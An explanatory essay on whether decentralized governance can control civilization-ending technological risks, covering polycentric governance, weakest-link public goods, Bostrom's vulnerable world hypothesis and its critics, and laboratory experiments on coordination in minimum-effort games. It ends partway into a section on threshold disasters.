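# Can Decentralized Governance Manage Civilization-Ending Technological Risks?

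## What decentralized governance means and which hazards are at issue

Decentralized governance is the making and enforcing of rules by several bodies, none of which can command all the others. Relations between states work this way, since no world government stands above them. Scholars dispute whether such an arrangement can manage a technology powerful enough to destroy civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Critics reply that an authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would hold power that nobody else could check, and would itself be a catastrophic risk. There is some evidence about the limit that Bostrom's hypothesis implies for dispersed authority, because states,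 firms and scientists have had to deal with ozone-destroying chemicals, smallpox, biological weapons, dangerous research on pathogens and nuclear weapons without a world government. They are now trying to deal with artificial intelligence (AI).

### Polycentric governance

The most developed account of decentralized governance began with American city government. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described metropolitan areas with overlapping towns, districts and agencies as polycentric, meaning that they had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Critics in the 1950s had seen these areas as chaotic. The centers formed a system only if they took account of one another by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by turning to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action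 and global environmental change*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2010), quoted this definition and applied it to climate change.

A polycentric system can therefore contain courts, treaties and national governments, but no single body commands all the others. Ostrom gave larger units work that small ones do badly, such as dealing with members who do not contribute, restraining local tyrants and paying for major scientific research. She also thought an international climate treaty was a necessary step, but objected to doing nothing until one existed. *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) likewise lists overarching institutions among the features of a polycentric system.

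The evidence on how well decentralized governance works is mixed. In studies of American policing, Ostrom and her colleagues never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at providing direct services to citizens. But a police department that performs poorly can improve later, which is impossible after a catastrophe that ends civilization. Baldwin and colleagues reviewed the wider research and found both successes and failures, with little explanation of why the results differed. Most of the studies they reviewed covered two years or less, which is far too short to show whether an arrangement can contain a rare disaster.

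### From no coordination to central control

Four arrangements mark out the range of possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Each actor, for itself alone | Nobody |
| Polycentric governance | Several centers that take account of one another | The centers, through agreements, competition or shared ways of settling conflicts |
| Hegemonic enforcement | States, with the dominant ones having the most say | One or a few dominant states |
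| Central control | One body, for everyone able to cause the harm | The same body |

National defense is a familiar case of central control within a country. A state can tax its citizens, conscript them and jail those who refuse, as the economist Scott Barrett observes in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). No institution has such powers over states. United Nations peacekeeping comes closer to hegemonic enforcement, because the members of the Security Council, especially the five permanent ones, decide which operations to support and pay most of the cost.

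Hegemonic enforcement is the hardest of the four to score. There is no world authority, but a weak state under pressure from a strong one may face something close to a command. A success of this kind is poor evidence either that voluntary cooperation works or that the world needs a single ruler. Scoring also depends on the level of governance, since a scientist may work under strict national law while her government answers to no higher authority.

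Universal membership in a treaty also does not amount to central control. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. But a legal duty does not create an enforcer, and sometimes the duty is limited. The International Health Regulations bind every member of the World Health Organization that does not explicitly reject them. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the regulations then in force required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret and, as Barrett points out, broke no legal obligation to report it. Within weeks the disease had spread around the world.

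Without an outside enforcer, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by joining and obeying. Barrett illustrates this with the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. Each country is better off if both cut their pollution than if neither does, but each would most like the other to do all the cutting. They can sign an agreement under which each cuts only as long as the other does. If Canada cheats, the United States has good reason to stop cutting too, and Canada knows this, so it has good reason not to cheat. The threat is weaker with many parties. If a hundred countries stopped cutting in order to punish one defector, they would mostly hurt themselves, so the defector can guess that they will not do it. When the United States declined to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the other countries went ahead without it.

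### Additive, weakest-link and best-shot problems

How much harm one defector can do depends on how people's separate efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) noted that theorists had usually assumed efforts simply add up, and he described two other rules. Here x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the efforts of n people, and X is the protection they all get.

- **Additive:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Darkness over a town is an example. Every household that switches off its outdoor lamps makes the stars a little easier to see, and one that leaves them on spoils little.
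- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). Hirshleifer's example, as *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts it, is an island whose people build dykes against the sea. The lowest dyke sets the level of protection for everyone.
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). When a family hunts for a lost set of keys, one successful searcher is enough.

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied the same division to states. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives three examples. Slowing climate change does not depend on Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. One country alone could provide a missile system to divert an asteroid.

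Hirshleifer found that voluntary cooperation falls less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) agreed with the theory. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, explains why. Let P(X) be the probability that a system holds, which rises with protection X at a decreasing rate, and let P′(X) be the gain from one more unit of protection. Suppose that a working system is worth 1 to each of n identical people and that each unit of effort costs 1.

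When efforts add together, a person acting alone stops when P′(X) = 1. The group would want effort to continue until nP′(X) = 1, because all n people benefit from each unit, so the shortfall grows with the size of the group. Under the weakest-link rule, raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit from everybody. The group gains nP′(x) and contributes n units, so it wants to stop at P′(x) = 1, just as each person does. Nobody can free ride, because protection fails if any one person's effort fails.

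This result depends on two conditions. First, people must expect the others to do their part, since a high dyke beside a low one is wasted. Without that expectation, a whole community can settle at a low level of protection that no single member has a reason to leave. Second, people must be alike. Varian shows that if their costs differ, protection settles where P′(x) equals the highest individual cost, so the least willing person sets the level for everyone. Adding more people makes the system less reliable, because a very reluctant person is more likely to be among them. Someone who places no value on the system contributes nothing, and the minimum falls to zero. The argument for central control rests on that kind of person, since neither goodwill nor a well-designed bargain among the others will persuade them to contribute.

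The distinction also limits how far Ostrom's argument about the climate applies to other hazards. Cities and states can usefully cut emissions before a treaty exists because their cuts add up. With a dangerous pathogen, precautions in ninety-nine countries do not keep people safe if a hundredth country can still release it.

Few real hazards fit one formula. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described cases between addition and the minimum, in which the smallest contributions count most but larger ones still matter. One hazard may also require several kinds of effort. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, treats the surveillance of mail-order DNA as a weakest-link problem, because a dangerous order needs only one country with poor checks, while developing a new antibiotic is a best-shot problem. It is therefore safer to choose a formula for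 each protective measure than for "biological risk" as a whole.

### Many independent actors

Arithmetic supplies another argument for central control. Suppose that each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that their failures are independent. One actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is

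1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each actor's yearly risk p is 0.1%, ten actors produce a combined yearly risk of about 1%, a hundred produce 9.5%, and a thousand produce 63%. To reduce the combined risk from a thousand actors to 1%, each would have to become about a hundred times safer.

Under this formula, the danger can be reduced without a central ruler. A chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, supplier or skill that every builder needs, can keep n small, and shared safety rules can lower p. Failures may also be linked, for instance when everyone copies the same faulty design. The chance of at least one disaster is then lower than the formula gives, though several may strike together. Even under central control, a single actor with the same p of 0.1% has a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster over a century. But if a technology becomes cheap enough for thousands of people to use alone, voluntary restraint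 has to be almost perfect.

Unilateral action can cause harm even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine agents who all want the common good and can each take some step without the others' consent. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse. In one example, a single agent would wrongly take a harmful step about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one takes it rises to about half. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, to do it. The proposed remedies include pooling information and holding a majority vote among those able to act. None requires a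 world authority, but agents must comply with them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also concede that mavericks who defied their contemporaries have often done good.

### Three questions for each case

The first of three questions about each historical case is whether authority was really dispersed. The answer depends on who could make rules for whom and what happened to those who broke them, which a treaty's membership list doesn't show.

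Whether a hazard was controlled is sometimes close to a yes-or-no question, since a disease either still circulates or does not. For other hazards, control is a matter of degree, and Barrett suggests comparing what states achieved with what would have been best for the world as a whole. A treaty can fail by that standard even if it works exactly as written.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the arrangement caused the control, because a cheap substitute, a technical obstacle, pressure from a great power or luck can produce the same outcome. Luck is a serious alternative explanation where disasters are rare. If ten actors each carry a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster, they have a 61% chance of getting through fifty years without one, even if nobody governs them. Fifty years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of good governance unless something else shows that the rules had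 an effect, such as a government giving up a program or a supplier refusing a shipment.

None of the historical hazards was certain to end civilization. Even for an artificial pandemic, the expert estimates that Johnson cites put the chance of human extinction at up to 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Historical cases can show whether and how dispersed authorities restrained dangerous activities. But civilization survived all of them, and an arrangement whose past failures were survivable can look safer than it would be against a hazard where a single failure could end civilization.

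## Bostrom's argument that dangerous technology requires stronger central control

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

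The argument has five steps:

1. The urn may contain a black ball.
2. If research continues, someone will eventually draw it.
3. Under present forms of government, enough people or states would then use it to devastate civilization.
4. Secrecy, deterrence and other mild remedies work against some black balls but not against all of them.
5. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.

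### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, while police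 raid homes and execute anyone who has the forbidden materials.

Real nuclear bombs are expensive because of the fissile material, not the energy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nobody in 1933 could have known that fissile material would be an obstacle.

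### The semi-anarchic default condition

The hypothesis is about a world that keeps three features of the present one. Bostrom calls them the "semi-anarchic default condition":

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
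- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the bar below human extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies despite reasonable objections. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if civilization would recover from the damage done by any possible invention.

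### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing everywhere, and global governance if some states refuse to provide it |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
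| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets" | Neither remedy is reliable |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

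Type 2a needs no such people. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to be able to strike back after an attack because enough of its missiles, especially those on submarines, would survive. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have suffered relatively little damage, so even a peaceful government might have attacked out of fear. Better domestic policing would not have helped, because the states themselves would have been the danger. A race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure if a developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

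Global warming would be a Type 2b vulnerability if past emissions had put the world on course for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. The harm adds up across many emitters, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The hard part is getting every government to punish its polluters.

Bostrom illustrates Type 0 with strangelets, hypothetical particles of "strange matter". Physicists calculate a negligible chance that an experiment could start converting the whole planet into such matter, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, and the bomb produced 15. In a Type 0 case, even well-coordinated governments would agree to go ahead, so a world authority might approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that policing and global governance together would deal with most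 vulnerabilities.

### Why milder remedies fall short

Giving up all technological development is hardly realistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favor giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also supports differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can gain time, but it cannot solve a problem for which no adequate protection exists.

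Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover what one person conceals. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Controlling materials works well when they are scarce, as fissile material is, but not when every household already has them. One actor's greater caution achieves little if others press ahead.

Bostrom estimates that changing the motives of half the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, would reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that one person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of destructive people needed to devastate civilization could therefore vary by several powers of ten. If one person is enough, persuasion has to reach everyone. Halving the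 residual reduces the number of destructive people by a factor of two, or about 0.3 of one power of ten. If the uncertainty spans four powers of ten, the risk falls by about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, which is within Bostrom's range.

The same difficulty arises in Type 2b cases. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects a saving of under 1% would tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them instead of 1%, they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

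### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what effective preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a central system. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how rulers could use such a system.

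Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and he gives no engineering estimate for it. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom considers building such a system before a black ball appears and leaving it mostly unused, because there may not be time to build it afterward. International agreements can take decades, but there could be only hours or days of warning if, for example, a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom concedes that building the system in advance would create "turnkey totalitarianism".

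Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He lists some dangers of surveillance and world government, such as entrenched despotism, but deliberately leaves them out of the calculation. In an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, he stressed that both have huge downsides. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories.

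### Is there a black ball?

Nielsen proposes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Many positions lie between the two. Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now doubts it. He does not think ordinary testing can settle the matter, because the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies and the harm each could do depends on what else exists. Fire, for instance, is easier to deal with where there are fire engines and building codes.

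Anderson suggested in the interview that easy nuclear explosions would have made the Earth too unstable for life to evolve, so our existence rules them out. According to the Amara transcript, Bostrom answered that some things are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. Nielsen adds that nature tries arrangements of matter at random, while someone who understands chemistry can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Fire would be unknown there until someone learned enough chemistry to start it, and it might then spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the reply still defeats the claim that a black ball is impossible, though it gives no evidence that one exists.

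The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related belief that small groups can do more and more damage. He has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme imagined cases lead to bad rules for ordinary ones.

The best answer to Hanson's objection is that a black ball could arrive without any prior trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience with earlier explosives was no guide to a weapon based on new physics. But Hanson's objection still weakens the practical case for drastic measures. If that case is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, someone has to estimate the probability without a trend or a test to base it on.

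Inventions may also protect people. A cheap vaccine might defeat an engineered virus without any surveillance, and some critics conclude that faster progress is safer. Bostrom accepts that the urn may hold "golden balls" of this kind but says that nobody knows the order in which the balls will come out. Timing matters because a vaccine has to reach most people before the attack, while the virus may need only one release. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because it benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it. He thinks neither Bostrom nor the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who also advocates protective technology, has solved this problem.

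### Could the remedy be worse?

A government strong enough to stop every black ball could also devastate civilization. Some of the worst disasters in history were famines and massacres that governments inflicted on their own people. A world government would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It might also have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom suggests it could keep in case a state broke away. And rulers with the power to prevent a catastrophe may not use it that way, just as many states subsidize fossil fuels when they could tax them.

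Bostrom made some of this case himself in an earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. When one state adopts a ruinous system, its people may emigrate, and other states may overtake it or intervene, but a bad singleton leaves people nowhere to emigrate and no outside power to intervene.

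Bostrom gives several replies in his later paper. A careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in panic. Its designers could use "structured transparency", so that the system could operate only with permission from several independent parties and would show officials only the information they needed. And even if the project made tyranny more likely on balance, protection against a Type 1 catastrophe might justify the added risk. The last reply depends on how the two risks compare, and Bostrom estimates neither. His argument therefore does not establish that a world with a strong central authority would be safer.

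Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while protecting liberties at least as well as today's institutions do. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong guarantees, not mathematical proof. He does not yet have a design, but he finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight, because this leaves designers many obvious safeguards to try.

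Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. Creeping totalitarianism could produce more people who want to destroy civilization, which would increase demand for surveillance. The effect is plausible, but a novel cannot show how large it is. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests that the effect would add little risk, because if halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5% to 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount.

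### Looking into the urn first

Ćirković also asks why anyone should draw balls blindly. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which others. He compares this to a good mechanic's mental map of a car, which covers what the groups of parts do and which are likely to fail, but not every part in detail. Governments could then avoid the dangerous branches, whereas Bostrom's remedies would mostly deal with a danger after someone had discovered it. Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by arguing that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, declared that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of.

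He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's remedies. Bostrom allows that the balls may have textures that give clues to their color, and he includes risk assessment among the possible countermeasures. But he points out that assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure, and that it can increase risk by spreading dangerous information. A map that marked every black ball would also be useful to the apocalyptic residual, and someone would still have to keep every laboratory away from the marked branches. Even so, a good map could make that job much smaller, because governments could watch a few kinds of equipment or research instead of everyone's daily life.

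### One authority or many

Bostrom's argument requires less central control than the global institution he often describes, which could compel every state to do its part. Each state could provide preventive policing within its own borders. He says global governance could rest on a dominant superpower or on "powerful multilateral institutions". It would need authority only over the gravest dangers. His 2005 definition of a singleton even covers a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. If enough people adopted such a code, the rest would gain by joining, so the code would enforce itself without a world government.

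Bostrom's argument requires prevention to be extremely reliable. He says that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, not even one state could be allowed to go without adequate safeguards. If 193 states each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of failing to prevent such a release, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18% per year. To reduce that to 1%, each state could fail only about once in 19,000 years.

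A single authority replacing the 193 states would have to watch the same people in the same places, so the change would not by itself improve these figures. It would help by forcing careless governments to meet the standard of the best, but it could also spread a single design flaw to every country.

The strongest reason for an authority that can use force is that some states may refuse to cooperate. Bostrom wants governance that works even when states have very strong incentives to cheat or stay out. A self-enforcing agreement cannot hold then. A decentralized arrangement can meet his standard only by changing states' incentives, for example with trade penalties or control of a chokepoint, until refusing no longer benefits them. Bostrom doubts that states can improvise this in time. He notes that they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and then, after decades of effort, agreed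 to only limited disarmament. But he acknowledges in a footnote that they dealt successfully with ozone depletion.

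## What laboratory groups do when one failure hurts everyone

Voluntary protection against a weakest-link hazard works only if people expect one another to do their part. Economists have studied whether such expectations last without an authority by paying volunteers to play games in which the least careful player determines the result for the whole group. Large groups usually fail, even though everyone would earn the most if everyone were careful. Several rule changes help many of these groups succeed, and none of them gives one player command over the others.

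### The minimum-effort game

Each player privately picks an effort from 1 to 7. Let e be the player's own effort and m the lowest effort in the group. In the standard version, the player earns

60 + 20m − 10e

points. A unit of effort costs the player 10 points, and a unit added to the group's minimum brings everybody 20. Here are the earnings for three of the seven levels:

| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
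|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | – | – | 70 |

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 130, and anyone who drops to 6 earns only 120, so players have no incentive to free ride. But a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns just 10, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70. Any effort level that all players share, including the worst, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone.

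Suppose each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore needs to be only slightly more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of eight, each of the seven others must be about 91% likely to choose 7, and in a group of 16 the figure is over 95%. With 193 players, one for each state in the earlier example, it would be 99.6%. A group can therefore fail even if no member is selfish, because its members are slightly unsure of one another.

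Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which players sometimes make mistakes. Low effort is the rational choice in this model, because the higher a player aims, the more likely it is that someone else's effort will be lower. They think the model fits governments, which changed course repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The classic experiment is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play the game repeatedly, and from the fourth round on, somebody in every group chose 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and in 12 of 14 pairs both players settled on 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later experiments. By the fifth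 round, the groups had reached these levels:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Groups that had fallen to 1 did not recover on their own. Weber also cites experiments in which large groups struggled even when their members could communicate.

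### Slow growth and the choice of partners

Weber suspected that large firms coordinate successfully because they start small. He began with pairs and added players, nearly always one at a time and on a schedule everyone knew, until there were twelve. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen all the earlier results. Five of the nine kept the minimum at 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five reached 7. In all five control groups, which started with twelve players, the minimum fell to 1.

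Three more groups also grew, but their newcomers joined without knowing what had happened before, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. A small group's good record helps only if newcomers know about it and the existing members know that the newcomers know. People also tend to expand too fast. In a related experiment, Weber let "managers" set the pace of growth, and all four made this mistake at first. Two started again more slowly and reached twelve people with minimums of 6 and 7.

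A treaty among careful states could likewise admit new members gradually, but states outside it could still release a pathogen. The players waiting in Weber's experiment could not hurt the group before they joined.

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players refuse to interact with careless members. Groups of 8 or 24 people played 30 rounds. In each round, players chose an effort level and named the people they wanted to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's benefit depended on the lowest effort among their own partners. Dropping a partner also had a downside, because having fewer partners reduced earnings proportionally.

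Nine of the ten eight-person groups that could choose their partners reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Their minimum averaged 6.3 over the whole game, compared with 2.9 in the eight fixed groups, whose members had to interact with everyone. Three of the fixed groups also reached 7 for a time. With 24 people, groups that could choose partners averaged a minimum of 5.4, while in the fixed groups someone chose 1 in every round. Riedl and colleagues ran only three groups of each kind at this size, but the difference is very large, and greater than with eight people.

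Excluding low-effort players produced these results. When a partner's effort was below a player's own and the lowest among that player's contacts, the player dropped them 38% of the time. Players dropped partners who tried at least as hard as they did less than 1% of the time. In over 70% of cases, low-effort players who lost a partner this way raised their effort, and the others soon took them back. About half the time, the player who cut a link lost money in the short term. From round 11 on, at least 97% of the possible links in the large groups were active, so the threat of exclusion had made actual exclusion almost unnecessary.

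Exclusion punished careless players and protected the others from them. One member of a large group kept lapsing into low effort, and some of the others eventually cut that person off permanently. States cannot separate themselves as completely. Many closed their borders during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Caparrós and Finus question how long this can work in an interconnected world. When a hazard crosses borders, exclusion has to work as a punishment, by withholding something else the careless party wants, such as trade.

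### Longer play

Groups might also learn to cooperate if they had more time. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl Ehrhart reported in 1998 that, among groups of eight players, one of six reached the best outcome in 10-round games, three of six in 30-round games, and five of six in 90-round games. But the total prize money was the same for every game length, so players in the longer games also had less at stake in each round and may have been more willing to experiment.

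A later experiment in Copenhagen varied the number of rounds and the stakes separately, with 312 people in groups of four. Three of the 38 groups that played 10 rounds reached the best outcome, as did four of the 40 that played 50. Raising the stakes fivefold made no clear difference either. The more careful players usually came down to the minimum, whereas in the long games of the 1998 experiment the least careful players had often raised their effort. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the Copenhagen result does not prove that more rounds never help, but more rounds alone do not reliably solve the problem.

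### Institutions that players form themselves

Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested something closer to a treaty. Groups of eight in Innsbruck first played ten ordinary rounds. In each of the next ten, they could form an institution in three steps:

1. Each player announces whether to join.
2. Those who want to join learn how many others do, and each must confirm. A single refusal dissolves the institution.
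3. Each member proposes an effort, and the lowest proposal becomes the effort of every member. Outsiders choose for themselves at the same time.

The institution protects members from being let down by one another, although it cannot punish anyone or make members do more than they proposed. If one member proposes 7 and another proposes 3, both make an effort of 3 and pay only for 3, so a high proposal carries no risk once everybody has joined. In theory, players who allow for small mistakes by others should all join and propose 7.

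The nine groups had 90 opportunities to form an institution. They started one every time and confirmed 80, of which 41 included all eight players. The average minimum was 4.4, much higher than the 1.5 in groups without this option but still well short of 7. Even the institutions that included everyone averaged only 5.6, and they became less common as the rounds went on.

Caparrós and colleagues also ran a riskier version, in which anyone whose effort exceeded the group's minimum earned nothing. Players there almost always insisted on full membership, confirming 45 of the 46 institutions that everyone had joined but only 3 of the 32 incomplete ones. In the ordinary game, players had confirmed 39 of 46 incomplete ones. The average minimum effort in the riskier game was 3.5 with institutions and 1.7 without, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because one group without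 the option chose 7 in all twenty rounds. States may likewise refuse to take burdensome precautions under a treaty that leaves out even one country if being let down would do them great harm.

In these institutions, the software carried out the members' decision, so nobody had to wonder whether the others would keep their word. Under a treaty, states need verification (checks by others that a party is doing what it promised), which may be incomplete.

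### Paying the least willing party

All the players in these games had the same costs and benefits. Real parties differ, and the least willing one sets the level of protection for everyone. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* shows that an agreement among unequal parties fails unless some of them pay others. Without such payments, any agreement that raises the lowest contribution makes the least willing party worse off, so that party leaves.

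In a simple example, two countries each pay Q²/2 to provide protection Q. The rich country gains 10Q from it, and the poor one gains nothing. On its own, the poor country provides no protection, so neither country has any. Their combined net gain is 10Q − Q², which is greatest at Q = 5. At that level, the rich country is 37.5 better off and the poor country is 12.5 worse off. If the rich country pays the poor one any amount between 12.5 and 37.5, both gain, and a payment of 25 splits the surplus equally. The agreement is self-enforcing because a country that leaves loses its share of the surplus.

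A party that places no value on protection can be paid to cooperate instead of coerced, provided that others value protection enough to pay. Caparrós and Finus propose a scheme in which each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of the total surplus. They find that an agreement of all countries can be stable if one or a few want much more protection than the rest. But when countries differ in ways that make an agreement stable, the gains from cooperation tend to be small. In 2020 they listed experiments with unequal players and side payments as a gap in the research, so side payments have weaker experimental support than exclusion. Side payments also cannot be relied on to buy off somebody who wants the disaster to happen.

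### Disasters with a threshold

Some hazards become catastrophic only when a group's total precautions fall below a threshold. Members' contributions add up, but near the threshold one member's shortfall can ruin everyone.

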